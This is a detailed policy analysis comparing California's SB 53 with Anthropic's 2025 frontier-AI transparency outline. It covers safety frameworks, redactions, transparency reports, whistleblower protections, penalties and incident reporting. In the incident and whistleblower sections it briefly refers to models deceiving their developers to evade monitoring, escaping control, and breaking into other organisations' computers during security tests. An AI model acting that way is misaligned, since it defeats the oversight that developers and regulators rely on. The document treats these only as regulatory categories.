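The enacted text of SB 53, archived by AGORA, requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework describing how it "approaches" ten subjects. The table lists these subjects in the law's order, followed by the items that appear only in the outline Anthropic published in July 2025.

| Subject | Where it appears | Difference |
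|---|---|---|
| 1. National and international standards, and industry best practice | Both, in part | Anthropic mentions the "standards" a company uses, without specifying whose |
| 2. Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | Both, in part | Anthropic requires capability tests but not thresholds |
| 3. Safeguards against catastrophic risk | Both | Little difference |
| 4. Review of test results and safeguards before release or extensive internal use | SB 53 only | Anthropic has no such review |
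| 5. Use of outside assessors | SB 53 only | Anthropic's outline does not mention them |
| 6. How the framework changes | Both | SB 53 also covers when a modified model needs a new report |
| 7. Security of unreleased model weights | SB 53 only | Anthropic's outline does not mention it |
| 8. Response to critical safety incidents | SB 53 only | Anthropic's outline does not mention them |
| 9. Internal governance | Both, in part | Anthropic requires only the name of a responsible officer |
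| 10. Risks from internal use, including models that get around oversight | SB 53 only | Anthropic's outline does not mention them |
| List of the models covered | Anthropic only | SB 53's framework applies to all the company's frontier models |
| Employees' channels for raising concerns | Anthropic only | SB 53 requires a channel, but not a description of it in the framework |
| Confirmation before release that the framework is in effect | Anthropic only | SB 53 has no separate confirmation |
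| Copies of every version for five years | Anthropic only | SB 53 requires this only for redacted material |

Five of the law's ten subjects have no counterpart in Anthropic's outline. Four of them (outside assessors, the security of weights, incidents and internal use) were already in the bill that Wiener published the day after Anthropic's post. The bill's sponsors told the Assembly committee that the parts on internal use and cybersecurity mirrored the California report, and that other parts came from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, the scorecard the report had relied on.

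The September amendments added the topics of standards, governance and review before release. They also added the words "comply with", which bring the law closer to Anthropic's "develop and follow". This change is weak evidence of Anthropic's influence, because the July bill already required developers to "implement" their protocols, which arguably meant the same thing.

Thresholds are probably the most important of the ten subjects. A threshold is a level of ability at which a company treats a model as dangerous and responds. Wiener's 8 July text covered only testing procedures, and the committee's staff pointed out that companies' own documents relied on thresholds. Google had defined a critical level for cyberattacks as significant help with high-impact attacks that makes them at least ten times cheaper. OpenAI's high-risk threshold for biology was meaningful help to novices in creating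 known threats. An outsider could at least try to measure a tenfold saving, but would find it harder to judge whether help is "meaningful". SB 53 allows a framework to use either kind of wording.

The staff wanted thresholds because outside experts could test a model against them to check the developer's account. That works only if the developer states the threshold precisely and describes its test well enough for someone else to repeat it. The July bill would have required developers to describe how far outsiders could reproduce their assessments and what the developer would do when a model reached each threshold. The law omits the first requirement and replaces the second with a general description of how the developer applies safeguards.

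The July bill also required developers to describe all this "in specific detail". The trade associations objected, and their best example was cybersecurity. They compared the requirement to a bank posting online its camera positions, its guards' routines and how often it empties the vault. The worry is reasonable, but the bill already let a company redact anything that would endanger its security. Lawmakers removed the phrase, which also freed companies from being specific about thresholds and tests, most of which would not help someone steal a model.

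The word "approaches" loosens the duty further, so a developer that uses no outside assessors can probably satisfy the fifth subject by saying so. The staff described the July bill as requiring developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks, and the final wording is no stricter.

A company writing its first framework can copy an example published by METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The example is written as if by an imaginary developer, with sample wording and blanks to fill in, and draws mainly on the European Union's code of practice. Such templates weaken the complaint that a framework requirement favours established companies, because they make compliance inexpensive. They also make it easier to produce a respectable-looking document that commits the company to very little.

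### Yearly review and the 30-day rule

Under SB 53, a large frontier developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate", so a company can make no changes if it finds the framework still adequate. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts Broad AI Safety Measure Mandating Standardized Disclosure and Transparency Practices*, a law firm's summary, incorrectly describes this as a duty to update the framework every year.

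Under SB 53, a company that materially modifies its safety framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification for the change. Anthropic's outline requires neither a yearly review of the framework nor a justification for changes.

SB 53's 30-day rule lets a framework change take effect before the public hears of it. Suppose a company raises its threshold for biological weapons on 1 March, releases a model on 10 March that would have crossed the old threshold, and publishes the new framework on 31 March, within the deadline. The statute doesn't specify whether the old version, still on the website on 10 March, bound the company that day, so either the company broke its own framework or the rules the public could read no longer applied.

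The law doesn't define "material", so the company makes the first judgment about which changes it has to explain. It also doesn't require the company to publish a marked-up copy or keep the old version online, so a reader who hadn't saved the old version would have to rely on the company's account of what had changed.

Even so, the rule improves on the voluntary practice that Zhu documented, because a large frontier developer now breaks the law if it makes a material change without explaining it. Anthropic was right that the law stops companies from quietly abandoning their commitments, at least when the change is material, but they can still do so openly.

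### Redactions

Anthropic's proposal and SB 53 both let companies redact parts of what they publish. SB 53 allows redactions that are "necessary" to protect trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It omits the broadest ground in Anthropic's proposal, confidential business information.

Like Anthropic's outline, SB 53 requires a company to explain its redactions. The company must describe the "character and justification" of each one, but only as far as the reason for secrecy allows. Chamber of Progress, an industry group, complained in July that even these descriptions could reveal business strategies or weaknesses. The limit on what a company must describe already addressed most of this concern. For example, a company could write that it had removed details of its access controls for cybersecurity reasons, which would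 not help an attacker.

Nobody outside the company routinely checks whether a redaction was necessary. SB 53 requires developers to keep the unredacted information for five years, so an investigator could look at it later. SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General ask for the full protocol. SB 53 has no such clause, so the state would have to use its general investigative powers.

In June 2026, Anthropic proposed a better check on redactions, in which an independent evaluator would see the unredacted risk report and publish an opinion on whether the redactions were appropriate. Anthropic also suggested limiting redactions so that readers of the public version could still reach a similar conclusion about the level of risk as someone with all the company's information. SB 53's test is whether a redaction protects particular secrets, so a developer could meet that test and still publish a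 report from which nobody could judge the risk.

### Transparency reports and system cards

Under SB 53, a frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. "Deploy" means making the model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A company therefore does not have to publish a report when it gives a model to an outside laboratory for safety tests, but it does when it offers the same model to a few paying customers as a preview. Anthropic's outline does not define "deploy".

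Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must include seven basic facts:

- its website
- a way for people to contact it
- the model's release date
- the languages the model supports
- the kinds of output it produces, such as text or images
- its intended uses
- any general restrictions or conditions on its use.

Most of this information would appear on an ordinary product page. The contact requirement may be the most useful for safety, since it gives a researcher who finds a dangerous flaw a way to report it. Birch, the invented company with $300 million in revenue, would have to tell the public which languages its model supports, but not whether the model can help someone make a nerve agent or whether Birch had checked.

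SB 53 also requires large frontier developers to include in their model reports summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments under the framework, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, and the other steps they took to fulfil the framework. The Future of Privacy Forum's explainer, *California's SB 53*, lists these summaries among the duties of all frontier developers, but the statute requires them only from large ones.

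The summaries cover assessments the company carried out under its framework, so a company that commits to fewer tests there has fewer results to summarise. The committee's staff had noticed a similar problem in voluntary model cards, the forerunners of system cards. The cards varied so much in depth that they could make some models falsely appear safer than others. The Legislature declared in the law's findings that "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" was necessary. SB 53 makes reporting mandatory but standardises only the list of topics, so two companies can still run different tests, set different thresholds and publish results that can't be compared.

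Under SB 53, a company doesn't have to write a separate transparency report if it publishes the required information in a larger document, such as a system card. This rule applies separately to the basic facts and the risk summaries, so a company could probably put them in different documents. Companies that already publish thorough system cards have little to add beyond details such as a way for people to contact the company. The law also encourages, but doesn't require, disclosures that match or exceed industry best practice.

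Companies also have considerable say over when an updated model needs a new report. SB 53 requires a company's framework to describe how it decides that a model is "substantially modified", so a developer could release a series of updates that each fall below its own threshold but together change the model a lot. Anthropic's outline had a narrower trigger, the addition of "a substantial and new capability", which would not cover a release that kept the same model but removed its safety filters. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed also requiring a new system card when a company deploys a model with materially weaker safeguards than a comparable earlier model.

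### What the July bill would have disclosed

The bill as amended in July 2025 would have told the public much more about each release by a large developer.

| Information published at release | Anthropic's system card | SB 53 as amended in July 2025 | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic facts such as languages and intended uses | Not required | Not required | Required of every frontier developer |
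| Results of risk tests | Summary | Results and the reasoning behind them | Summary, from large developers |
| Whether the model reached a danger threshold | Not required | Required, with the action taken | Not expressly required |
| Outside testers | Not required | Length and extent of access, independence, and restrictions on them | Extent of their involvement |
| Reasons for releasing the model | Not required | Required, with the limitations of the tests | Not required |
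| Certificate of compliance with the framework | Required, on the company's website | Not required | Not required |

The 8 July text required a developer to explain its decision to deploy a model only if the deployment "would pose a catastrophic risk". Few companies would have published that explanation, because it meant admitting that the release was dangerous. The committee's amendments removed the condition. A large developer would have had to give its reasons for deploying each model its protocol covered, describe how it made the decision and acknowledge the limitations of its tests. It could have reused an earlier explanation if its reasoning hadn't materially changed.

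The sponsors traced this requirement to the California report's advice on safety cases, which are developers' arguments that a model is safe enough to release. The law keeps little of the requirement. Under the framework's fourth subject, a company has to describe how it reviews test results when it decides whether to release a model, but it doesn't have to explain any particular decision. If a model reached the company's own threshold for biological weapons and the company released it with new filters, the company would have had to explain in the July report why it thought the filters were enough. In the report required by the law, it could list only the test result and the filters.

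The July bill would also have required more disclosure about outside testers. A developer would have had to publish how long testers had the model before release, how extensive their access was, whether they were independent, and what limits it had placed on their work or on what they could tell the public and the government. The law requires only a summary of "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". A company that gave a tester three days with a model and forbade it to publish anything without permission could therefore report that an outside evaluator had tested the model for biological risks, which would reassure most readers more than it should.

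The July bill would have made companies disclose, in each report, the kind of influence over outside assessors that *Frontier AI Auditing* later described.

The Future of Privacy Forum cites the removal of testing disclosures as an example of how lawmakers had narrowed the requirements since SB 1047. This slightly overstates the change, since large developers must still summarise their tests and results. Compared with the July bill, the law mainly omits disclosures that readers need to decide how much weight to give those results.

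Chamber of Progress argued that detailed transparency reports would erode companies' competitive edge and show malicious actors where a model's safeguards were weak. Those are reasons to keep some test details private, which the bill's redaction clause allowed. They are poor reasons to hide how long a tester had access to a model, because that information would help neither competitors nor malicious actors.

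### Can a company be trusted to write its own standard?

The main criticism of both texts is that they make companies follow rules the companies write themselves. A developer could comply with SB 53 by publishing danger thresholds so high that no model would reach them for years, then following its framework. The Legislature acknowledged in its findings that safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care", but the law doesn't impose a duty of care.

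Legislators had stricter bills to draw on. SB 1047 included a duty of reasonable care. New York's RAISE Act, as passed by the state's Legislature, would have prohibited releasing a frontier model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", the Future of Privacy Forum noted.

A company may also weaken its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the change and a reason, and the law sets no standard for the reason. The company could cite competitors' riskier releases, a ground that OpenAI had already written into its own policy. If several companies did this, each citing the others, all their frameworks could become weaker without anyone breaking the law.

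Defenders of this approach reply that a fixed standard would soon be out of date. Anthropic made this argument about testing methods in July 2025. The trade associations made a similar one about safeguards, saying that a developer should not be "beholden" to a safeguard because it appears in a published protocol if a better one becomes available.

Companies can revise their policies quickly. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026. The second came thirteen months after the first, but Anthropic issued five between 24 February and 8 July 2026. It could do this because the policy is voluntary and separate from the framework it publishes under SB 53. If a statute had fixed the contents of the first version, the Legislature would have needed to amend the law repeatedly to keep up. The revisions weren't necessarily all improvements,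 though, since a company can revise a policy because of new evidence or because an old promise has become inconvenient.

The trade associations' point about safeguards is weaker, because a company can change its framework first and publish the new version within 30 days. However, the duty to comply discourages precise promises. The state could penalise a company for breaking them, so a cautious legal department will prefer vague ones. The audits in the July bill would have encouraged precision by exposing passages too unclear to check.

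The argument about outdated standards does little to justify removing the provisions that lawmakers cut between July and September. Rules requiring a company to explain why it released a model, disclose the restrictions on its outside testers, or describe how far others can reproduce its results will not go out of date when testing methods improve. The Legislature could also have required companies to publish a weaker framework before relying on it and still left them free to change their methods.

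SB 53 could tighten frameworks over time without a new statute. The first subject a framework must address is national and international standards and industry best practice, so companies will have more to cover as those standards develop. But a company only has to describe its approach to incorporating them. If a credible international standard for biological testing appeared in 2027, a developer could adopt only part of it and explain why. Critics would then have a specific standard to compare the framework with, which they lack now.

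Anthropic accepted much of the criticism in June 2026, when it wrote that "self-assessment is not enough". As a new safeguard, it proposed that an independent evaluator examine the models, question the developer and publish a review of the developer's latest risk report, including any disagreement about how dangerous the models were. It did not propose that the government write the frameworks, and its list of what a framework must contain was still short and close to the one from July 2025.

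## False statements, whistleblowers and penalties

Large frontier developers write their own safety rules under SB 53, and usually only their employees would know if a developer broke them. Anthropic proposed protecting those employees through existing whistleblower law. California relied on the same law and added protections, mainly for safety staff.

### How a ban on lying protects employees

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code forbids employers from silencing or punishing employees who report a suspected violation of law to certain recipients, such as government agencies and supervisors. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the information reveals a violation, but is protected even if that belief is wrong.

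However, a company's safety policy is not a law, as the California report pointed out, so section 1102.5 usually doesn't apply when an employee reports managers for skipping a test that the policy promises.

Anthropic proposed to fix this by creating one new offence, lying about compliance. A developer would have to publish its framework and certify that it was following it. A developer that skipped a promised test would then have to admit it or publish a false certificate. Employees could report a false certificate as a violation of law, and existing whistleblower protections would cover them.

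The certificate matters because a company that never claims to follow its framework can't lie about doing so. Relying on existing whistleblower laws would also spare legislators from defining a whistleblower or writing new court procedures. But those laws vary, and Anthropic meant its proposal to work at state, federal or international level, so employees who report the same lie could be well protected in one jurisdiction and poorly protected in another.

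The mechanism doesn't help an employee whose company is truthful about a bad framework. Suppose a developer doesn't promise to test whether its model could help someone make nerve agents, runs no such test, and accurately certifies that it followed its framework. An employee who becomes convinced that the model could help someone make a nerve agent would have no false statement to report.

The outline that accompanied the post went a little further by including a duty to "develop and follow" a framework. Skipping a test required by the framework would itself be unlawful, so an employee could report it before anyone signed a certificate. Anthropic also wanted each framework to describe how employees could raise concerns and how the company protected them from retaliation, but it set no standard for either. When Anthropic restated the proposal in December 2025 as a model for federal law, it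 added that punishing employees who raise concerns about violations should be illegal.

### False statements under SB 53

SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or about how they manage that risk. It also prohibits large frontier developers from making such statements about whether they have implemented their frameworks or are complying with them.

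Anthropic's proposal banned only false statements related to a company's compliance with its framework. Suppose a company follows its framework but tells reporters that its model can't help anyone make a pathogen, although its own researchers have found that it can. SB 53 forbids that lie because it is about risk. Under Anthropic's outline, a prosecutor would have to argue that the lie was "related to" compliance with the framework. SB 53's bans also aren't limited to the documents the law requires, so on a plain reading they cover interviews and sales pitches.

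The two texts treat honest mistakes differently. Anthropic's outline would prohibit "intentionally false or materially misleading" statements, and Anthropic wrote in its post that enforcement should focus on purposeful misconduct. SB 53 doesn't require intent, but it exempts a developer's statement if it was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances.

A compliance officer might announce that all the promised tests are complete because she assumes they are, without asking the testing team. Her statement isn't intentionally false, so under Anthropic's wording the state would have to show that it was materially misleading. Under SB 53, a court could accept that she spoke in good faith and still find it unreasonable that she didn't ask, which gives companies a reason to check such statements before making them.

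Lawmakers added the exception in September. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed it among the changes made in response to opponents. The exception brought the bill closer to Anthropic's proposal, which focuses on deliberate lies, but did not adopt the proposal's test.

SB 53 linked false statements to whistleblower protection months before Anthropic published its proposal. As the Senate Judiciary Committee described it in April 2025, the bill protected employees who reported that a developer had made false or misleading statements about how it managed critical risk. It did not make the statements themselves unlawful. Anthropic proposed making false statements unlawful but did not propose new whistleblower protections. The enacted law prohibits false statements and protects whistleblowers.

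### Breaking a framework openly

SB 53 also requires a large frontier developer to comply with its own framework, and a breach can bring a penalty even if the developer makes no false statement. For example, a developer that skips a test it promised in its framework breaks the law even if it discloses this on its website.

This means employees can report a skipped test as a violation of law as soon as the company breaks its commitment to run it, without waiting for a false statement. For large frontier developers, this largely closes the gap that the California report identified.

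SB 53 requires a company to follow only the safety framework it publishes under the act. Anthropic, for instance, keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document, so an employee who reports a breach of that policy alone has not necessarily reported a violation of law. But if Anthropic publicly claims to be following the policy when it isn't, the claim is probably a false statement about how it manages catastrophic risk, which SB 53 prohibits no matter which document contains the promise.

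A company can also reduce its exposure by promising less. Bullock and Arnold warned the California expert group about this when they objected to protecting only reports of policy breaches. SB 53's whistleblower chapter partly addresses their concern by also protecting some employees who report a danger when the company has broken no rule.

### What the whistleblower chapter adds

The new chapter, sections 1107 to 1107.2 of the Labor Code, applies to every frontier developer, regardless of revenue. It protects "covered employees", defined in the statute archived by AGORA as those responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Those incidents include certain thefts of model weights, losses of control and cases in which a model deceives its developer.

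The definition clearly covers people who test models for dangerous capabilities, and probably security staff who guard the weights. It's less clear whether it covers a researcher who trains models and notices one evading its monitoring. Coverage depends on what an employee is responsible for, and companies write their own job descriptions, so a dispute over who qualifies seems likely.

A covered employee can report on either of two grounds, and needs reasonable cause to believe that the information shows one of them:

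1. Because of a catastrophic risk, the developer's work creates a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety.
2. The developer has violated the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, the part of SB 53 that contains the duties on frameworks, reports and false statements.

The first ground is narrower than it was in July, when a catastrophic risk was enough. Bullock and Arnold had suggested similar wording, "substantial and specific danger", as a broad test that would protect warnings about any serious threat to the public. SB 53 instead requires such a danger in addition to a catastrophic risk. An employee who expects a model to contribute to 20 deaths can't rely on the first ground, however specific the danger, because 20 deaths are too few to count as a catastrophic risk.

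The whistleblower chapter covers more models than the rest of the law, because its definition of catastrophic risk refers to foundation models, with no computing threshold. If a frontier developer distils its largest model into a small one, the small model needs no transparency report, but a covered employee can still report a catastrophic danger from it.

The chapter protects employees who report to the Attorney General, federal authorities, their own managers, or a covered colleague who can investigate or correct the problem. Employees can use the Attorney General's existing whistleblower hotline. The chapter does not cover reports to journalists, legislators, outside researchers, or the Office of Emergency Services, which collects SB 53's incident reports. A covered employee who reported to that office would have to rely on section 1102.5.

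Developers may not use contracts or policies to prevent these disclosures. This limits non-disclosure agreements, an issue the California report had not resolved. Developers must also tell covered employees about their rights, either through workplace notices, with equivalent notice for new and remote staff, or in writing every year.

If a developer retaliates, the employee can sue. The employee must first show by a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not) that the report contributed to the punishment. The developer must then prove, by the stricter standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action for legitimate, independent reasons even without the report. For example, if a company fires an evaluator two weeks after a report and cites poor performance, it would need strong evidence that it would have fired the evaluator anyway.

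The employee can also ask for a temporary court order while the case continues. The court needs only reasonable cause to believe a violation has occurred, and must consider whether the company's conduct would deter other covered employees from speaking up. An appeal doesn't suspend the order. The company can still discipline the employee for unrelated conduct. A plaintiff who wins may recover legal fees.

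Most of these procedures were in the bill by April 2025, so Anthropic's July proposal can't be their source. They also add less to California law than they seem to, because Labor Code sections 1102.6 and 1102.62 already set a very similar burden of proof and similar rules on court orders for whistleblower reports protected by section 1102.5.

The trade associations argued in September that the whole chapter was unnecessary because existing law already protected employees who reported illegal conduct. They also thought "specific and substantial danger" was too subjective for research, where experts often disagree about what is risky. Their first argument resembles Anthropic's reliance on existing protections. But those protections help only if there is a law to violate, and before SB 53 few laws covered frontier model development. The second argument has some merit, though an employee who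 merely disagrees with colleagues about a risk would struggle to show reasonable cause to believe in a specific danger.

In its letter supporting the bill, Anthropic praised the whistleblower protections for covering "substantial dangers" as well as violations. The company had not asked for this broader coverage in its July proposal.

### A skipped test at an invented company

Elm, an invented large frontier developer, promises in its published framework to test each new model for help with nerve agents before release. Its managers skip the test to meet a launch date. Elm then certifies in its transparency report that it ran the test and found nothing of concern.

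A safety evaluator whose job was to run the test knows it was cancelled, and so does a product engineer who builds the chat application and saw the messages calling it off.

Elm has broken SB 53 at least twice, by not following its own framework and by making a false statement about its compliance. The evaluator is a covered employee and can report both violations under the new chapter. The chapter doesn't cover the engineer, who has no responsibility for the risk of critical safety incidents. But the engineer can still report both violations to the Attorney General under section 1102.5, because they broke the law. SB 53 expressly preserves this right for employees it doesn't cover.

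Anthropic had this route in mind. The engineer needs no special status, because the ban on false statements makes Elm's lie illegal, and existing law protects people who report it.

| | Safety evaluator | Product engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Report the skipped test or the false claim | Protected by SB 53 and section 1102.5 | Protected by section 1102.5 |
| Report a catastrophic danger when Elm has broken no rule | Protected by SB 53 | Generally not protected |
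| Anonymous internal channel | Elm must provide one | Elm doesn't have to |
| Notice of rights under SB 53 | Elm must give it | Elm doesn't have to |

The two employees' protections differ most when there is no violation. Suppose Elm's framework had never promised the test, and both employees came to believe that the model could guide a terrorist through making a nerve agent. The evaluator would be protected in reporting this to the Attorney General, but the engineer would be protected only if Elm had broken some other law.

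That is an odd result for a bill whose sponsors had argued that "AI researchers and engineers" would probably be the first to know of a danger. The July version covered everyone who performed services for a large developer, but the September amendments restricted the chapter to safety staff. The committee's list of changes includes contractors' loss of protection but omits that of employees outside safety roles.

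### Contractors and outside testers

The July text would have protected contractors, freelancers and unpaid advisers who worked on catastrophic risk, along with board members and corporate officers. It would also have barred a developer from using a contract to stop a company that assessed its models from reporting evidence of a catastrophic risk or a violation to the Attorney General, a federal authority or the developer itself.

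SB 53 does not extend its whistleblower protections to third parties. The committee's staff warned in September that this would leave out "red-teamers or auditors", who attack a system to find its weaknesses or check a company's compliance. Labor Code section 1102.5 is unlikely to help them because it protects employees. According to the staff, the RAISE Act that New York's Legislature had passed covered contractors as well as employees.

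If Elm had hired an outside laboratory to run the nerve agent test and then cancelled the contract, the laboratory's staff might know as much as Elm's evaluator. Elm could have put a confidentiality clause in the contract, and nothing in SB 53 would override it. The laboratory could also lose future business by speaking out.

The trade associations had suggested a separate clause that would have protected contractors without treating them as employees, a status with many other effects in employment law. Anthropic endorsed covering contractors in June 2026, when it proposed anonymous internal channels for both employees and contractors and a ban on retaliation against anyone who reports in good faith.

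### Anonymous channels inside companies

Under SB 53, a large frontier developer must let covered employees report dangers and violations anonymously within the company. An employee needs only a good-faith belief to make an internal report, a lower bar than the reasonable cause required for a report to the state. The company must send the employee monthly updates on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and responses with its officers and directors, except those accused in a report.

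This makes it harder for a middle manager to bury a complaint. If someone reports a skipped test, the directors will learn about the report and how managers responded, so they can't easily claim later that they didn't know.

Reporting concerns internally can expose employees to retaliation. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), a commentary from a group that campaigns on whistleblowing in AI companies, cites figures from the US Securities and Exchange Commission. In successful cases, 75 per cent of insiders had first reported internally, compared with 95 per cent in documented cases of retaliation. The two groups aren't strictly comparable, but if they were, retaliation would be about six times as likely for people who reported internally first. Some difference is to be expected, since a company is unlikely to punish an employee for a report it never hears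 about, but the figures still support SB 53's requirement of anonymity.

Anthropic published its policy for reporting breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy in December 2025, about two weeks before SB 53 took effect. Employees can report anonymously through an outside provider. Reports go to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, or to its president if they concern that officer. Anthropic has separate, unpublished policies for other kinds of misconduct. AIWI thought the published policy also seemed to cover research partners and evaluation organisations, outsiders of a kind SB 53 does not cover.

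AIWI described Anthropic as the first major AI company to publish its whistleblowing policy without pressure from regulators or a scandal. That is only partly right, because SB 53 was about to require the company to have a reporting channel, though not to publish its policy. OpenAI had published its policy in October 2024. The other four large companies that AIWI tracked (Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta and Mistral) had published theirs only in fragments or not at all.

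Anthropic's July outline would have improved on SB 53's treatment of whistleblowing by requiring each company to describe its internal process for reporting concerns in a public framework. SB 53 lets a company keep that process private, so outsiders can't judge whether an employee would be safe using it.

### Reports to the state and to outside evaluators

From 1 January 2027, California's Attorney General must produce a yearly report with anonymised totals of the employee whistleblower reports the office has reviewed. The individual reports are exempt from the state's public records law, but the Attorney General can share them with the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies.

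An employee who reports to the wrong recipient can lose the chapter's protection. For example, the chapter might not have protected Elm's evaluator if they had taken the evidence to a private nonprofit that tests AI models and Elm had then fired them for mishandling confidential information.

The evaluator is a covered employee, but the chapter doesn't protect disclosures to a private nonprofit, even about a catastrophic danger. To gain its protection, the evaluator would have had to take the same information to a manager, the Attorney General or a federal authority.

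If the evaluator had also made a protected report and could show that the report contributed to the dismissal, Elm would have to prove that it would have fired the evaluator anyway because of how they handled information.

### Penalties and the right to cure

The Attorney General can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation from a large frontier developer, depending on the violation's severity. Penalties apply to failing to publish or submit a required document, making false statements, failing to report an incident and breaching the company's own framework.

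The committee's staff described this as a cut from $10 million, which is correct for the worst cases. The July amendments had a sliding scale, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection set out in its first analysis. In this table, "dangerous" means the violation creates a material risk of death, serious physical injury or a catastrophic risk.

| Violation | Maximum in July 2025 | Maximum in SB 53 as signed |
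|---|---|---|
| Unknowing, not dangerous | $10,000 | $1 million |
| Knowing, not dangerous | $100,000 | $1 million |
| Unknowing, dangerous | $100,000 | $1 million |
| Knowing and dangerous, first time | $1 million | $1 million |
| Knowing and dangerous, repeated | $10 million | $1 million |

The maximum penalty fell only in the bottom row. It rose by a factor of ten or a hundred for most violations, so the trade associations had some reason to complain about a $1 million penalty for a paperwork error. But a court is unlikely to impose close to that for a late document, because the amount depends on the severity of the violation. The larger loss is that a company that knowingly endangers lives a second time faces no higher maximum than it did the first time.

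For companies of this size, $1 million is a small sum. At its October 2025 revenue rate, Anthropic took in that much every 75 minutes. Elm might owe more than one penalty, because it broke its framework and lied about it, but the law doesn't define how to count violations. The bad publicity from a lawsuit would probably worry Elm more than the penalty. Anthropic's July 2025 proposal didn't include a penalty amount, but in June 2026 Anthropic suggested that penalties should rise with repeated violations and with a company's global revenue.

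Anthropic's July outline would also have given companies 30 days to correct any violation, while SB 53 has no right to cure. The July version of the bill let a developer correct only its first violation in the lowest tier, and a developer could correct a late document by publishing it.

At Elm, a right to cure under Anthropic's terms could have let the managers run the missing test after the Attorney General contacted them, correct the report and perhaps pay nothing. The evaluator would have risked a career only to get the test run a month late. But the public benefits more from a prompt test than from a penalty two years later, and a company facing certain punishment has less reason to cooperate. The July bill sensibly reserved the right to cure for minor, unknowing breaches. Under SB 53 the Attorney General can still decide not to sue over a mistake that a company fixes quickly, but the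 company can't count on it.

Only the Attorney General can sue for these penalties. This avoids conflicting lawsuits, but if the office lacks the staff or the will to sue, nobody else can use the penalty clause to enforce the duties on frameworks and reports. The clause authorizes only monetary penalties, so the state cannot use it to halt a release, as a court order under SB 1047 might have done.

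Employees can enforce the whistleblower chapter themselves, so a retaliation suit could bring a skipped test to light even if the Attorney General had never investigated. However, the penalty clause does not cover retaliation. New York's RAISE Act, as passed by the Legislature, had a penalty of $10,000 per violation of its whistleblower rules.

The penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers. SB 53 bans Birch, the invented company with $300 million in revenue, from lying about catastrophic risk but sets no penalty if it does. The Attorney General might be able to use California's general law on unfair competition, since SB 53 leaves existing remedies in place. Because such a lie would still break the law, a Birch employee who reports it to the state can sue over any retaliation.

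## Incident reports and risks from internal use

Anthropic's July 2025 proposal did not require incident reports and contained almost nothing about models that only employees use. SB 53 covers both, but the information goes to a state agency, not the public. Anthropic praised these additions in its September 2025 letter supporting the bill.

SB 53 got its first serious test in July 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during security tests. It's doubtful that the law required either company to report anything.

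### What counts as a critical safety incident

The enacted text archived by AGORA lists four kinds of critical safety incident. This table compares them with Senator Wiener's text of 8 July 2025.

| Kind of incident | Text of 8 July 2025 | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Weight theft: unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changing or copying them | Always | Only if it results in death or bodily injury |
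| Catastrophic harm: a catastrophic risk comes true | Always | Always |
| Loss of control of a model | If it causes death, bodily injury, or damage to money or property | Only if it causes death or bodily injury |
| Deception: a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this | Always | Only if it also "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk" |

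Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in September 2025 that the amendments had limited some categories to events "that actually result in harm". That describes the changes to weight theft and loss of control, but the new condition on deception is about risk, and the staff didn't list it separately.

If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of the best model at Elm, the invented large developer, Elm would have had 15 days to tell the state under the July wording. Under SB 53, Elm would have nothing to report until the theft led to an injury, and it might never find out that a stolen copy was used in an attack abroad.

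The harm required for reporting also varies by type of incident. Weight theft or loss of control is reportable if it causes a single injury, while catastrophic harm must involve more than 50 casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. If a model escaped its developer's control and destroyed $900 million of property without injuring anyone, the developer would have to report it only if the model had also deceived the developer in the way the law describes.

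SB 53 broadly follows the California report, which recommended mandatory incident reporting by developers, with a narrow definition of an incident at first. But the report also listed "near misses" among the useful things governments learn about from such systems in other fields, and SB 53 leaves most of them out. A narrow definition could have included them. For example, thefts of frontier model weights would presumably be rare enough for an agency to handle reports of them all, including those that caused no harm.

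Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that if companies report only deaths and enormous losses, the government learns little that it wouldn't have heard anyway. They would require reports of model theft and loss of control even when nobody is harmed. They also object to making reporting depend on whether a model was deceptive or how much risk it posed, because a developer often can't tell until someone has investigated, and a report is supposed to start that investigation.

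### Deadlines and confidentiality

Under SB 53, a developer has 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency. Anthropic had asked for a 15-day period in 2024. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

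The 24-hour rule came from the July hearing of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The bill then sent reports to the Attorney General, and committee staff doubted that the Attorney General could respond quickly if, for example, a developer found that its model had helped someone make a bioweapon. In September, lawmakers also changed the recipient of ordinary reports to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). The California report had advised sending reports to agencies with relevant expertise, and Cal OES runs the state's cybersecurity centre, which hosts the reporting portal described on the office's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page.

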